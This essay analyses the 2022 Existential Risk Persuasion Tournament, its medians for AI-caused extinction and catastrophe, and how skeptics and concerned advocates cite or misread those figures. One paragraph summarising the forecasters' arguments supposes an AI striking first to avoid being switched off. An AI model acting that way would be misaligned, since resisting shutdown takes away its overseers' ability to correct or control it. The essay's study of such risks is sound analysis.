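# How skeptics and people worried about AI use the figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

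## The 2022 tournament and the figures it produced

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, asked 169 participants to estimate the probability that nuclear war, artificial intelligence or some other cause would kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Roughly half of the participants were specialists in such dangers. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. FRI published the results in July 2023.

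People have continued to cite two of those results outside the report. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The fear is that people might lose control of machines more capable than they are, or that someone might use such machines to kill on a scale that nobody could manage alone. Skeptics, who argue that this risk is very small or gets too much attention, have used the tournament to support their case. So have concerned advocates, who argue that the risk is large enough to need urgent action. How strongly either number supports an argument depends a good deal on how FRI obtained it.

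### Why FRI held a tournament

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock's earlier work included government-funded tournaments in which members of the public forecast world events, sometimes at least as accurately as specialists. Some entrants, known as superforecasters, kept doing very well over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be.

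As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own probabilities for various catastrophes that could befall humanity. Many people were citing the table even though it recorded one person's judgment. COVID-19 had arrived at about the same time, and some people claimed to have predicted it. When Karger looked for something more systematic, he found a quick survey from a conference, a few think-tank reports, and definitions of AI risk that ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction.

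Organizers of a forecasting tournament normally score forecasts against what happens, but they can't do that for 2100 in time to be useful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed pairing each question whose answer is decades away with a question about what other good forecasters will predict, which organizers can score within days. They called this a silver standard, compared with the gold standard of checking forecasts against events, and advised readers to treat it cautiously until it had proved reliable. The tournament has "persuasion" in its name because they also wanted participants to explain their forecasts. They argued that a probability alone persuades hardly anyone and that policymakers want reasons.

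### Who took part

In its public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, FRI asked for people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. FRI also wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, asked its contacts to publicize the tournament, and approached superforecasters personally and through the forum they share. About 500 people applied. Research staff then used publication records and work histories to decide who counted as an expert and in which field. Because the tournament had more questions about AI than about climate change, for example, FRI took on more AI experts than climate experts.

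The final count was 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with FRI reverses these figures, but it also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the total can't have been 80.) Only about 30 of the 80 experts were AI experts, and the well-known 3% figure comes only from them. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people who were willing to spend four months on the project, not a representative sample of any profession.

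### How it worked

Participants first made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields, and asked everyone to reconsider. Next it merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with one another on the same online platform. Finally, each team saw what the other teams had concluded, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest single AI training run would cost by 2024.

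At each stage participants wrote down their reasons along with their numbers, producing more than five million words in total. Matt Clancy, who used the tournament's forecasts of biological disaster in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Clancy treats the forecasts as the best available for that purpose, but adds that this does not make them correct.

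FRI paid cash prizes to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. It also set aside money for accuracy bonuses on the short-range questions, to be paid in 2024 and 2030. For the long-range questions, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest scored best. The rationale is that the best way to predict what careful, well-informed people will conclude is to work through the question carefully oneself.

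Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants were not paid for the accuracy of their own beliefs about the long-range questions, and that the report mainly presents these unpaid beliefs. The money depended on their guesses about each other's forecasts. Hadshar counts incentives among the features that set the XPT apart from ordinary expert surveys, which is fair for the exercise as a whole, but no money depended on the 0.38% or the 3%. Those figures are considered opinions from people who had good reason to think hard about the subject.

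### What counted as extinction and as catastrophe

FRI spent about six months wording its questions, because people can hardly have a useful disagreement if they define the terms differently. It settled on two outcomes. Extinction meant that no humans were left or that the world's population had fallen below 5,000. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity had died within five years, which is about 800 million people at the 2022 population. For the AI questions, AI had to be the cause.

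The medians came out as follows.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so more than nine-tenths of the risk they forecast falls in the second half of the century. The AI experts expected danger sooner, with over a third of their 3% risk by 2100 falling before 2050.

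The gap between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of extinction shrinks over time as a ratio, from 200 to 1 for 2030 to about 8 to 1 for 2100, but grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Karger sees a use for both measures. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, because the experts' figure gives an answer roughly eight times as large. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below, say, 5% should care about the level, because the superforecasters' 2.13% is already under that ceiling and the experts' 12% is far above it.

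Both groups gave AI the highest extinction risk of any single source. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, and the nuclear experts put it at about 0.5%. For catastrophe, however, the superforecasters rated the risk from nuclear war (4%) well above the risk from AI. Superforecasters and experts gave nearly identical extinction figures, around 0.004%, for asteroids, solar flares and other dangers that humans do not create. Karger infers from this only that the experts were not simply inclined to give higher numbers for everything. The groups agreed where there are data on how often an event has happened.

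The tournament also produced totals for all causes together, which are easy to confuse with the AI figures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 9% chance of catastrophe, while the median expert gave 6% and 20%. "Expert" here covers all the specialists, including those who worked on nuclear weapons, disease or climate. Even Karger mistakenly gave 6% and 1% as the medians for AI in the podcast interview, though he gave the right ones elsewhere in it.

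The totals can't be found by adding up the forecasts for each cause. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural dangers add up to less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. This isn't an error, because FRI asked for the total as a separate question, and medians of separate questions need not add up.

### Medians, and the spread behind them

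A median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, so with 29 AI experts it is the fifteenth. FRI focused on medians throughout. In data like these, one very high answer can pull the average far above what most people said. If four people put a risk at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 50%, the average is about 10%, which none of them believes, while the median is 0.1%.

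The real forecasts were just as lopsided. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, a re-analysis of the tournament's data, pools all the participants who answered the question on AI extinction, including specialists in other fields, and converts each forecast into a risk per year. The mean is about nine times the median. The short-range questions that have since resolved also provide some evidence in favor of medians. On those questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median was more accurate than relying on individuals by roughly one standard deviation.

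That evidence concerns questions with known answers, though, and a median doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. If every AI expert above the midpoint had answered 90%, the median would still be 3%. A sizable minority that expects disaster might matter a great deal to somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention, and the AI experts did include a more worried minority. Their 25th percentile for extinction by 2100 was 0.25%, their median 3% and their 75th percentile 12%. The superforecasters' 25th percentile was close to zero, their median 0.38% and their 75th percentile 1%.

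A quarter of the 29 AI experts, about seven people, were less worried than the typical superforecaster. Another quarter gave at least four times the 3% chance that people usually cite as the view of AI experts. That figure summarizes a group whose members disagreed with one another by more than the two groups' medians differ. The superforecasters were closer together in percentage points, with three-quarters of them at 1% or below, but their forecasts also varied widely in ratio, since a forecast near zero might be one in ten thousand or one in a billion.

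In the pooled data, once yearly rates are converted back into a risk for the whole period to 2100, the forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th, and the highest was about 92%. These figures exclude seven people who entered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. The re-analysis calls such answers nonsensical, and they are hard to defend as probabilities, because a forecaster who says zero is claiming that no evidence could ever change their mind. The zeros may have been shorthand for "too small to bother with". Either way, some participants evidently had little use for fine distinctions far below 1%, where many of the superforecasters' answers lie.

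### Four months of argument

FRI had hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer together, and participants did engage with the substance. In Hadshar's summary of the team write-ups, those who gave low numbers argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, that millions of people live in remote places which an AI would have little reason to target, and that governments would keep dangerous systems away from anything critical. They also doubted that the recent pace of progress would last. Those who gave high numbers replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, that it might have reason to strike first to avoid being switched off, and that people would hand over critical systems because doing so was efficient. They also pointed to engineered diseases and nuclear weapons as means that already exist or soon might.

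Few people changed their minds. For AI extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% in the private first stage to 0.38% at the end, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but as a ratio it only went from twelve to one to about eight to one. Karger does not make much of the change. The experts may have listened to the superforecasters, or they may have been reassured by the attention AI safety was getting in the news at the time. The usual test of statistical significance also assumes that forecasts are independent, which is doubtful here because the participants had spent months talking to each other.

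The 3% is the AI experts' estimate after a long argument with a more skeptical group. Most expert surveys involve no such argument, and one taken of the same people in June 2022 would have reported 6%.

Dropouts further complicate the comparison. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. Karger accepts that this was a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He is less worried about the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thinks those who left probably wouldn't have changed theirs much either, which is a reasonable guess.

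Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the stalled debate more on the format than on the people in it. One described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply, by which time the original train of thought was lost. Another had wanted live calls and doubted that comment threads suited a subject this complicated. A third wondered whether strong team loyalties had made people stubborn. Karger, who read the exchanges during the tournament, found some excellent, while others reminded him of ten-year-olds quarreling over something they did not understand. In a recurring exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would go no further.

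A better format might have helped, but probably not by much. FRI later brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and others hardly worried, for a project on AI alone. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. Karger's impression was that they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but their views still barely converged. This makes it hard to attribute the XPT's result to haste or inattention, and suggests the two groups were weighing the same arguments against different expectations of how events usually unfold.

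The XPT's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, and the participants have not updated them since. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, on 30 November.

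## How skeptics use the superforecasters' figure

A skeptic can draw on the tournament without knowing much about AI. All the argument needs is a reason to believe the superforecasters over the specialists. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. In earlier tournaments, superforecasters predicted world events at least as accurately as specialists, and sometimes more accurately.
2. In 2022 they spent months listening to specialists who believed in the danger and could win prizes for explaining it well.
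3. At the end, the median superforecaster still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%.
4. Someone who can't judge the arguments directly should therefore stay close to 0.38% and discount the specialists' greater alarm.

The superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolved within a year or two, and people dispute how far that record supports their forecasts for 2100. It is easier to show that they heard the specialists out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Skeptics can also point out that both groups' medians for AI extinction fell during the tournament, whereas a powerful case for danger should have raised the superforecasters' median at least a little.

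But the AI experts took part in the same debate, and their final estimate was still about eight times higher. If holding firm after months of argument counts in the superforecasters' favor, it counts in the experts' favor too. That leaves only the superforecasters' earlier forecasting record as a reason to prefer their figure. The months of discussion help the skeptic mainly by showing that the superforecasters had heard the case for concern.

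Skeptics who make this argument also have to explain why people who know more about AI would be more wrong about it. Readers of the tournament report suggested a few explanations soon after FRI released it. One pointed out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. Another argued that the jobs and standing of people who work on AI safety depend on the risk being high.

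The point about jobs is weak. As someone replied, AI developers profit from playing the risk down, and the same accusation could be made against anyone who studies nuclear war or climate change. The meetup figures are harder to dismiss, because people who already fear AI are more likely to specialize in its dangers and to spend four months on a tournament about extinction. Similar self-selection may have affected the superforecasters too, since a gifted forecaster who came to think the risk was high might have left general forecasting to work on AI.

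### Early uses

In July 2023, the month FRI published its report, a commenter made this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. The commenter wrote that Tetlock's earlier results had shown superforecasters to be significantly better at prediction than specialists, and concluded, "We should all revise our views on AI xrisk." The comment didn't include either group's figure, the date of the forecasts, or how far anyone should move. That last omission matters a good deal to a reader who starts at 50% but hardly at all to one who starts at 1%.

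Another participant in the discussion disliked the idea that "the forecasters" thought the risk was low, and knew excellent forecasters who disagreed. The participant's example was Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record. Its members had published much higher estimates of the risk in September 2022, while the tournament was still running.

People can trust the superforecasters and still take AI seriously. In the blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (21 July 2023), the writer preferred the superforecasters to the experts because they had a better record. The post quotes the superforecasters' totals for all causes together and notes that the experts' estimates were higher. The writer also noted that both groups ranked AI high among the threats, and called AI a genuine concern.

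A longer skeptical essay, posted later on the forum, relied on Tetlock's research but didn't quote the tournament. Its author argued that specialists consistently overestimate dangers in their own field, and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. A skeptic who wants to use the 0.38% figure can't rely on both arguments, because if forecasts beyond ten years are nearly useless, as the author believed, then so is a superforecaster's forecast for 2100.

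### The 0.12% figure

Robins (2025) makes the argument most explicitly, in a blog post of 12 June titled *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. P(doom) means a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. Robins had just debated someone who put it at roughly 50%. He went through his opponent's list of eleven claims that would contradict the case for doom, gave most of them a probability, and arrived at a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

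He then multiplied this figure by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials were not acting as though they feared for their lives. The result was 2.76%. Most of the reduction came from the superforecasters' view. Without it, he would have reached 13.8%. He called their view the strongest argument against AI doom he knew of.

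A commenter observed that these multipliers affected the result more than the eleven claims did. Together they multiply to 0.09, so even a person who started out certain of doom would have finished at 9%. This happens because Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors but applied them to the probability, when a Bayes factor multiplies the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Applying his three factors to the odds gives 3.8%, so the mistake barely affects his conclusion.

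Robins's evidence about the superforecasters has a more serious fault. He gave their "average P(doom)" as 0.12%, and wrote that nearly all of them had ended up in the skeptical camp after months of discussion with AI safety advocates. The number comes from FRI's later project with skeptical and concerned participants, which ran in April and May 2023, not from the tournament. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, and the concerned group gave 20%. Robins reported the study's dates in a footnote but left out the 20%.

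Jeroen Willems corrected this in the comments, pointing out that FRI had deliberately looked for forecasters who were skeptical about AI, so their answers are little evidence of what a random group of superforecasters would say. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the study, added that people routinely misread it, and that many of the skeptics thought AI would be enormously important but doubted that it would kill everyone. Someone made the same mistake elsewhere on the forum, describing the study's skeptical superforecasters as "a bunch of smart people with no particular reason to be biased", and another member explained how FRI had chosen them. That member did not object to the selection, since the study was about disagreement and needed participants with opposing views.

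The selection matters because a Bayes factor compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. By using 0.2, Robins was in effect treating the superforecasters' lack of worry as five times as likely if AI won't destroy the world as if it will. But FRI had picked the skeptical group for its lack of worry, so its members would have started with low estimates in either case. The factor should therefore be close to 1, which would leave his estimate not far below 13.8%. It might still be a little under 1, because the skeptics could have changed their minds during two months of argument but didn't.

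The superforecasters are still relevant, because FRI did not choose those in the tournament for their views on AI, and most of them gave low figures. Their median was about three times the later study's 0.12%, even though that study also counted a permanent collapse of civilization, which should have raised its figure. Robins could have made nearly the same argument using the tournament's figures, which are better evidence.

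The size of the discount would still depend on how superforecasters arrive at their numbers. If they mainly extend historical trends, as some of their critics believe, they would probably have given a low figure whether or not the danger was real, because no historical trend includes human extinction. If they are good at spotting when a trend is about to break, their low figure is much stronger evidence that the danger is small. The skeptical argument depends on which of these is true, and the figure itself can't show that.

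In 2025, someone on the forum put the skeptics' side well in a discussion of a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The median superforecaster in the survey gave a 0.15% chance of extinction by 2100. A reply noted that METR had asked for an intuitive impression, not a developed forecast, and suggested that people fall back on gut feeling because extinction has no good precedent. The original poster wasn't satisfied, and asked whether superforecasters weren't exactly the people with a record of finding sound methods for hard questions. They do have that record, but it comes from questions where events later exposed the bad methods.

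### A smaller discount in 2026

Robins kept the superforecasters' 0.2 for a while. He later referred to his 2025 post as "My P(doom) is 3.38%", with a starting figure of 37.5%. Multiplying 37.5% by the same three factors gives 3.38%, so he had evidently changed some of his other probabilities but not the discount.

By 6 August 2026, Robins had dropped his discounts for failed prophecies and for the apparent calm of developers and officials (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, 2026). He kept one for the superforecasters, though he now suspected them of underrating AI and was wary of relying on a record built on near-term questions. He also replaced the 0.12% figure with results from a survey that FRI had run in May and June, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity at 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100.

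His new method was a weighted average that gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% to his own estimate, which had risen to 42.22%. The result was 17.42%. The superforecasters' exact number has little effect on an average like this, and even if it had been zero, the result would have been 16.9%. Robins acknowledged that the weight was largely arbitrary and that he could have combined the estimates on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 5%, and there is no settled rule for choosing between the two methods.

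He never used the superforecasters' figure to argue that AI risk deserved no attention. In 2025 he wrote that people should try to lower a 2.76% chance of doom, and in 2026 that policymakers should give the risk serious attention.

### Better-known voices

These examples come from a blog and forum discussions. A limited search found no prominent economist, technologist or think tank citing the 0.38% figure as evidence against AI risk, though some may well have done so.

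The economist Harford (2026) comes closest in his 22 October column, *The problem with P(doom)*. He recalled Tetlock's recipe for honest forecasting (define the outcome, set a deadline and wait) and remarked that waiting is not much use when the outcome is everyone's death. He then quoted forecasts from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that FRI launched in September 2026. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

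AI models produced those forecasts. Harford did not mention the 2022 tournament or its superforecasters, and he wasn't asking anyone to defer to the dashboard. He doubted that swapping P(doom) estimates was a good way to begin a conversation about regulating AI, though he thought preventing AI from killing everyone was one of the subjects that deserve serious conversation. He also complained that attention to AI distracts people from other dangers, naming nuclear war first. The tournament gives skeptics firmer support for that complaint.

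### Nuclear war compared with AI

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe at every date FRI asked about. Hadshar gives their medians for both dangers.

| By | Catastrophe, nuclear | Catastrophe, AI | Extinction, nuclear | Extinction, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.50% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |

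The superforecasters considered nuclear war 50 times as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and almost twice as likely to do so by 2100. The 2030 comparison strongly supports the case for governments to concentrate on the dangers of the next few years. A skeptic who says that AI gets too much attention compared with nuclear weapons can fairly quote both comparisons as the view of people with no professional stake in either subject.

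Nuclear war's lead over AI on catastrophe shrinks at later dates, however, and on extinction the order reverses. The superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI by 2050 is three times their figure for nuclear war, and by 2100 it is about five times. The reversal makes sense if they thought a nuclear war would leave survivors. Dividing their 2100 medians for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that about one AI catastrophe in six would cause extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. This is a rough guide, because the medians come from separate questions.

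So the comparison helps skeptics who care most about preventing enormous numbers of deaths, but it weakens the case for dismissing AI extinction in particular. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' catastrophe figures don't make AI the main danger, but do make it about half as dangerous as nuclear weapons, a risk few people would call negligible. When FRI asked participants where some extra money should go, both groups gave AI the largest share.

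### Further support for the skeptics

A lesser-known result of the tournament favors the skeptics more than the 0.38% does. Among both superforecasters and experts, those who best predicted what others would forecast tended to give lower estimates of the danger. In Hadshar's breakdown, the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, below the 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

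If people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting the future, then the most capable AI experts agreed with the skeptics. Some evidence supports this link for short-range questions, but none does yet for questions about 2100. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, however, and their median for catastrophe was 3%, a little above the superforecasters' 2.13%. The superforecasters' higher scores also came entirely from predicting one another, as they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may just know each other's opinions, since they are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

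Newer surveys also weaken the objection that the superforecasters would have changed their minds after ChatGPT. In 2026 they gave a 2.4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, close to the tournament's 2.13%, and a 0.88% chance by 2050, close to its 0.73%. Only their figure for 2030 changed much, rising from 0.01% to 0.1%. Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The tournament's AI experts had said 0.35% and 5%.

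The groups that answered in 2026 were not the same people as in 2022, so the fall from 5% to 2% doesn't show that any individual became less worried. Still, a skeptic writing now would do better to quote these surveys than the tournament. They came after four years of rapid progress in AI, and the superforecasters' estimates for 2050 are within a factor of about two of the experts', compared with a factor of seven in the tournament. But the surveys cover catastrophe, so they can't replace the 0.38% figure for extinction.

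### What a bare 0.38% leaves out

Quoting only the 0.38% estimate for extinction makes the superforecasters look less worried about AI than they were. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times as high. A skeptic who claims that AI won't cause mass death should quote that figure instead. Most policies meant to prevent extinction would also be worth having against a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity.

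The number also combines a judgment about whether very powerful AI will exist with one about what it would do. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labor or that had transformed the world just as profoundly. Of the 88 superforecasters who had answered the AI questions, 78 replied. In the tournament, these 78 had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When they supposed that AGI had arrived, their median for human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. FRI defined extinction less carefully in this follow-up, so the comparison is approximate.

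The superforecasters' estimates were therefore low in good part because they doubted that such systems would appear in time. A skeptic who shares that doubt can use the 0.38% as it stands. Someone who expects AGI soon, as Robins did in 2025 when he gave it an 85% chance of arriving by 2040, should compare his own estimate with the 1% or the 3%. Both are still far below the 30% Robins started from, so they would have given him a reason to lower his estimate, but a weaker one than the 0.12% he used.

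## How concerned advocates use the figures

Skeptics who use the tournament to argue against fears about AI have to trust the superforecasters over the specialists, but concerned advocates can use either group's figures. Some quote the AI experts' 3% or 12% as what specialists believe. Some dismiss the superforecasters' figure as outdated or uninformed and quote a survey with a higher number. Others accept the superforecasters' 0.38% and argue that even this is alarming.

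AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to the public, discusses the figures on an undated page titled *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*. The page reports both groups' median estimates, explains in a footnote why the superforecasters' may be too low, and concludes that even the lowest estimates are "worryingly high".

### Quoting the experts

The AISafety.info page rounds the experts' medians to 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' to 0.4% and 2%. It omits the deadline of 2100. It also describes the experts as specialists in AI and other relevant fields, which fits the full group of 80 but not the 30 or so who gave the experts' figures. The page also lists much higher personal estimates, including AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI. The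 experts' 3% looks moderate beside Christiano's 20%, but the two estimates use different definitions and deadlines.

In September 2024, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, quoted the 3% and the 0.38%. Its main point was that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, which they put at 30%. It also cited a roughly 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. The newsletter presents all four figures as results of the tournament, but the last two come from FRI's later project with 22 skeptical and concerned participants.

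Robins made a similar mistake with the later project's 0.12%. Here the error weakens the argument less, because 30% is more striking when it comes from people FRI had chosen for their lack of worry. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the 30% covered both extinction and disasters in which AI cut the population by half or more and left people much worse off. The newsletter concluded only that the disagreement runs deep and that people have to plan their careers without knowing who is right.

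PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, gives little prominence to the experts' estimates. Its *List of p(doom) values* ranks dozens of public figures and groups from most to least worried. The superforecasters are near the bottom, and the experts' 3% and 12% appear only in a note to the superforecasters' entry. PauseAI warns that people define p(doom) differently and often give no deadline, but it ranks them all on one scale. Because PauseAI can quote scientists at 20% or 50%, it has little reason to emphasize a group of specialists at 3%.

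In July 2023 a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement said they often saw people cite the median AI expert's "2%" as a reason to take the risk seriously, and wondered how reliable such numbers were. FRI had also surveyed members of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in 10,000, instead of a percentage. An FRI employee, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, since most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would reduce the experts' 3% to 0.003%.

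Advocates can accurately quote 3% as the median forecast of 29 AI specialists who joined a long tournament, but not as the view of AI researchers in general. FRI did not draw a representative sample, and many of its experts had ties to effective altruism. Larger surveys of the wider field are available.

### Quoting a higher survey

When 80,000 Hours posted its interview with Karger on the Effective Altruism Forum, the introduction called the tournament "recent". A reader strongly downvoted the post, objecting that the data were from 2022, outdated and misleading. The reader offered to withdraw the vote if the post made the date clear, pointed to a paper by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, as newer evidence, and quoted a 16.2% risk of extinction or severe disempowerment.

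The complaint about the date was fair, but the 16.2% is a mean, while the tournament's figures are medians. PauseAI notes that the medians in the researchers' survey were between 5% and 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The survey's 16.2% is about 43 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but a median of 5% is only about 13 times as high. That 5% is also less than twice the tournament experts' 3%, and slightly below the 6% they gave before debating the superforecasters. Since the survey question counted disempowerment as well as extinction, the researchers may have been no more worried about extinction than the tournament's experts were.

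The November 2025 treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites another result from the same survey. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The proposal presents this result, alongside warnings from the heads of AI companies, as evidence of a broad consensus that the danger is significant. It concludes that governments and companies must together halt the race to build superintelligence.

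The drafters state the survey's condition. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance varied with the version of the question, reaching 51% in one, and the drafters cite the version with the lowest share. They don't mention that most respondents to that version gave less than 10%, and the passage doesn't cite the tournament. A researcher who gives a 2% chance may well consider the threat significant, so the survey is compatible with the consensus the drafters describe. It offers less support for halting development, which has its own drawbacks.

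PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* opens with another average, a 14% chance that superintelligent AI leads to very bad outcomes, and asks whether the reader would board a test flight if engineers gave the plane the same chance of crashing. The comparison would work nearly as well with the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, since hardly anyone would board a plane that crashes about once in 263 flights.

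Advocates who reject the low figure as uninformed have to say what the superforecasters got wrong. The AISafety.info footnote gives a reason that can be checked against events. The superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would produce a year of 15% economic growth by 2070, and tournament participants had already underestimated AI progress on two standard tests, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. An advocate who rejects the superforecasters' 0.38% as poor forecasting but still relies on the experts' 3% has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to both.

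*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives a less testable reason. Its writer's own estimate was much higher than the tournament's and didn't change after the writer read the results. The writer suspected that people with very low estimates don't understand the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but acknowledged that this suspicion might be biased. That caution is warranted, because if a low estimate is itself taken as a sign of ignorance, no group of forecasters could ever provide evidence that the risk is low.

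Some other forecasters with good records give higher numbers. In 2022, Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. In a comparison published by Hadshar, the figure for extinction by 2100 from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was 1.9%. That is about midway between the tournament's two groups. Choosing one of these sources for its higher number is no better than choosing the superforecasters for their lower one.

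### Alarm at 0.38%

Another argument is that even low estimates are cause for concern. In July 2023, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* favored the superforecasters' estimates over the experts' but still called their totals for all causes "troublingly high". AISafety.info cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who put the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 0.4% but thought that major efforts to reduce it were justified. When the forum discussed METR's 2025 survey, one reply called even 0.15% scary and a reason to spend more. The original poster agreed that it sounded scary, but thought it might be low enough to raise the question of what would be lost by delaying technological progress.

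These reactions rest on a simple calculation. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill gives the expected number of deaths, an average over all the ways the future might go. With 8 billion people alive, the tournament's figures for 2100 give the following expected deaths.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38%, or about 30 million expected deaths | 3%, or 240 million |
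| Catastrophe | 2.13%, or at least 17 million | 12%, or at least 96 million |

The catastrophe figures are minimums because they are based on exactly a tenth of humanity dying. The rows overlap, since a disaster that killed everyone would also count as a catastrophe, so adding them together would count extinction twice.

The lowest figure in the table is still 17 million expected deaths, about as many as a major war would cause. Someone who regards expected deaths as a reason to act therefore has one whichever group is right. The choice between the two figures affects how much to spend, but not whether the problem deserves any attention.

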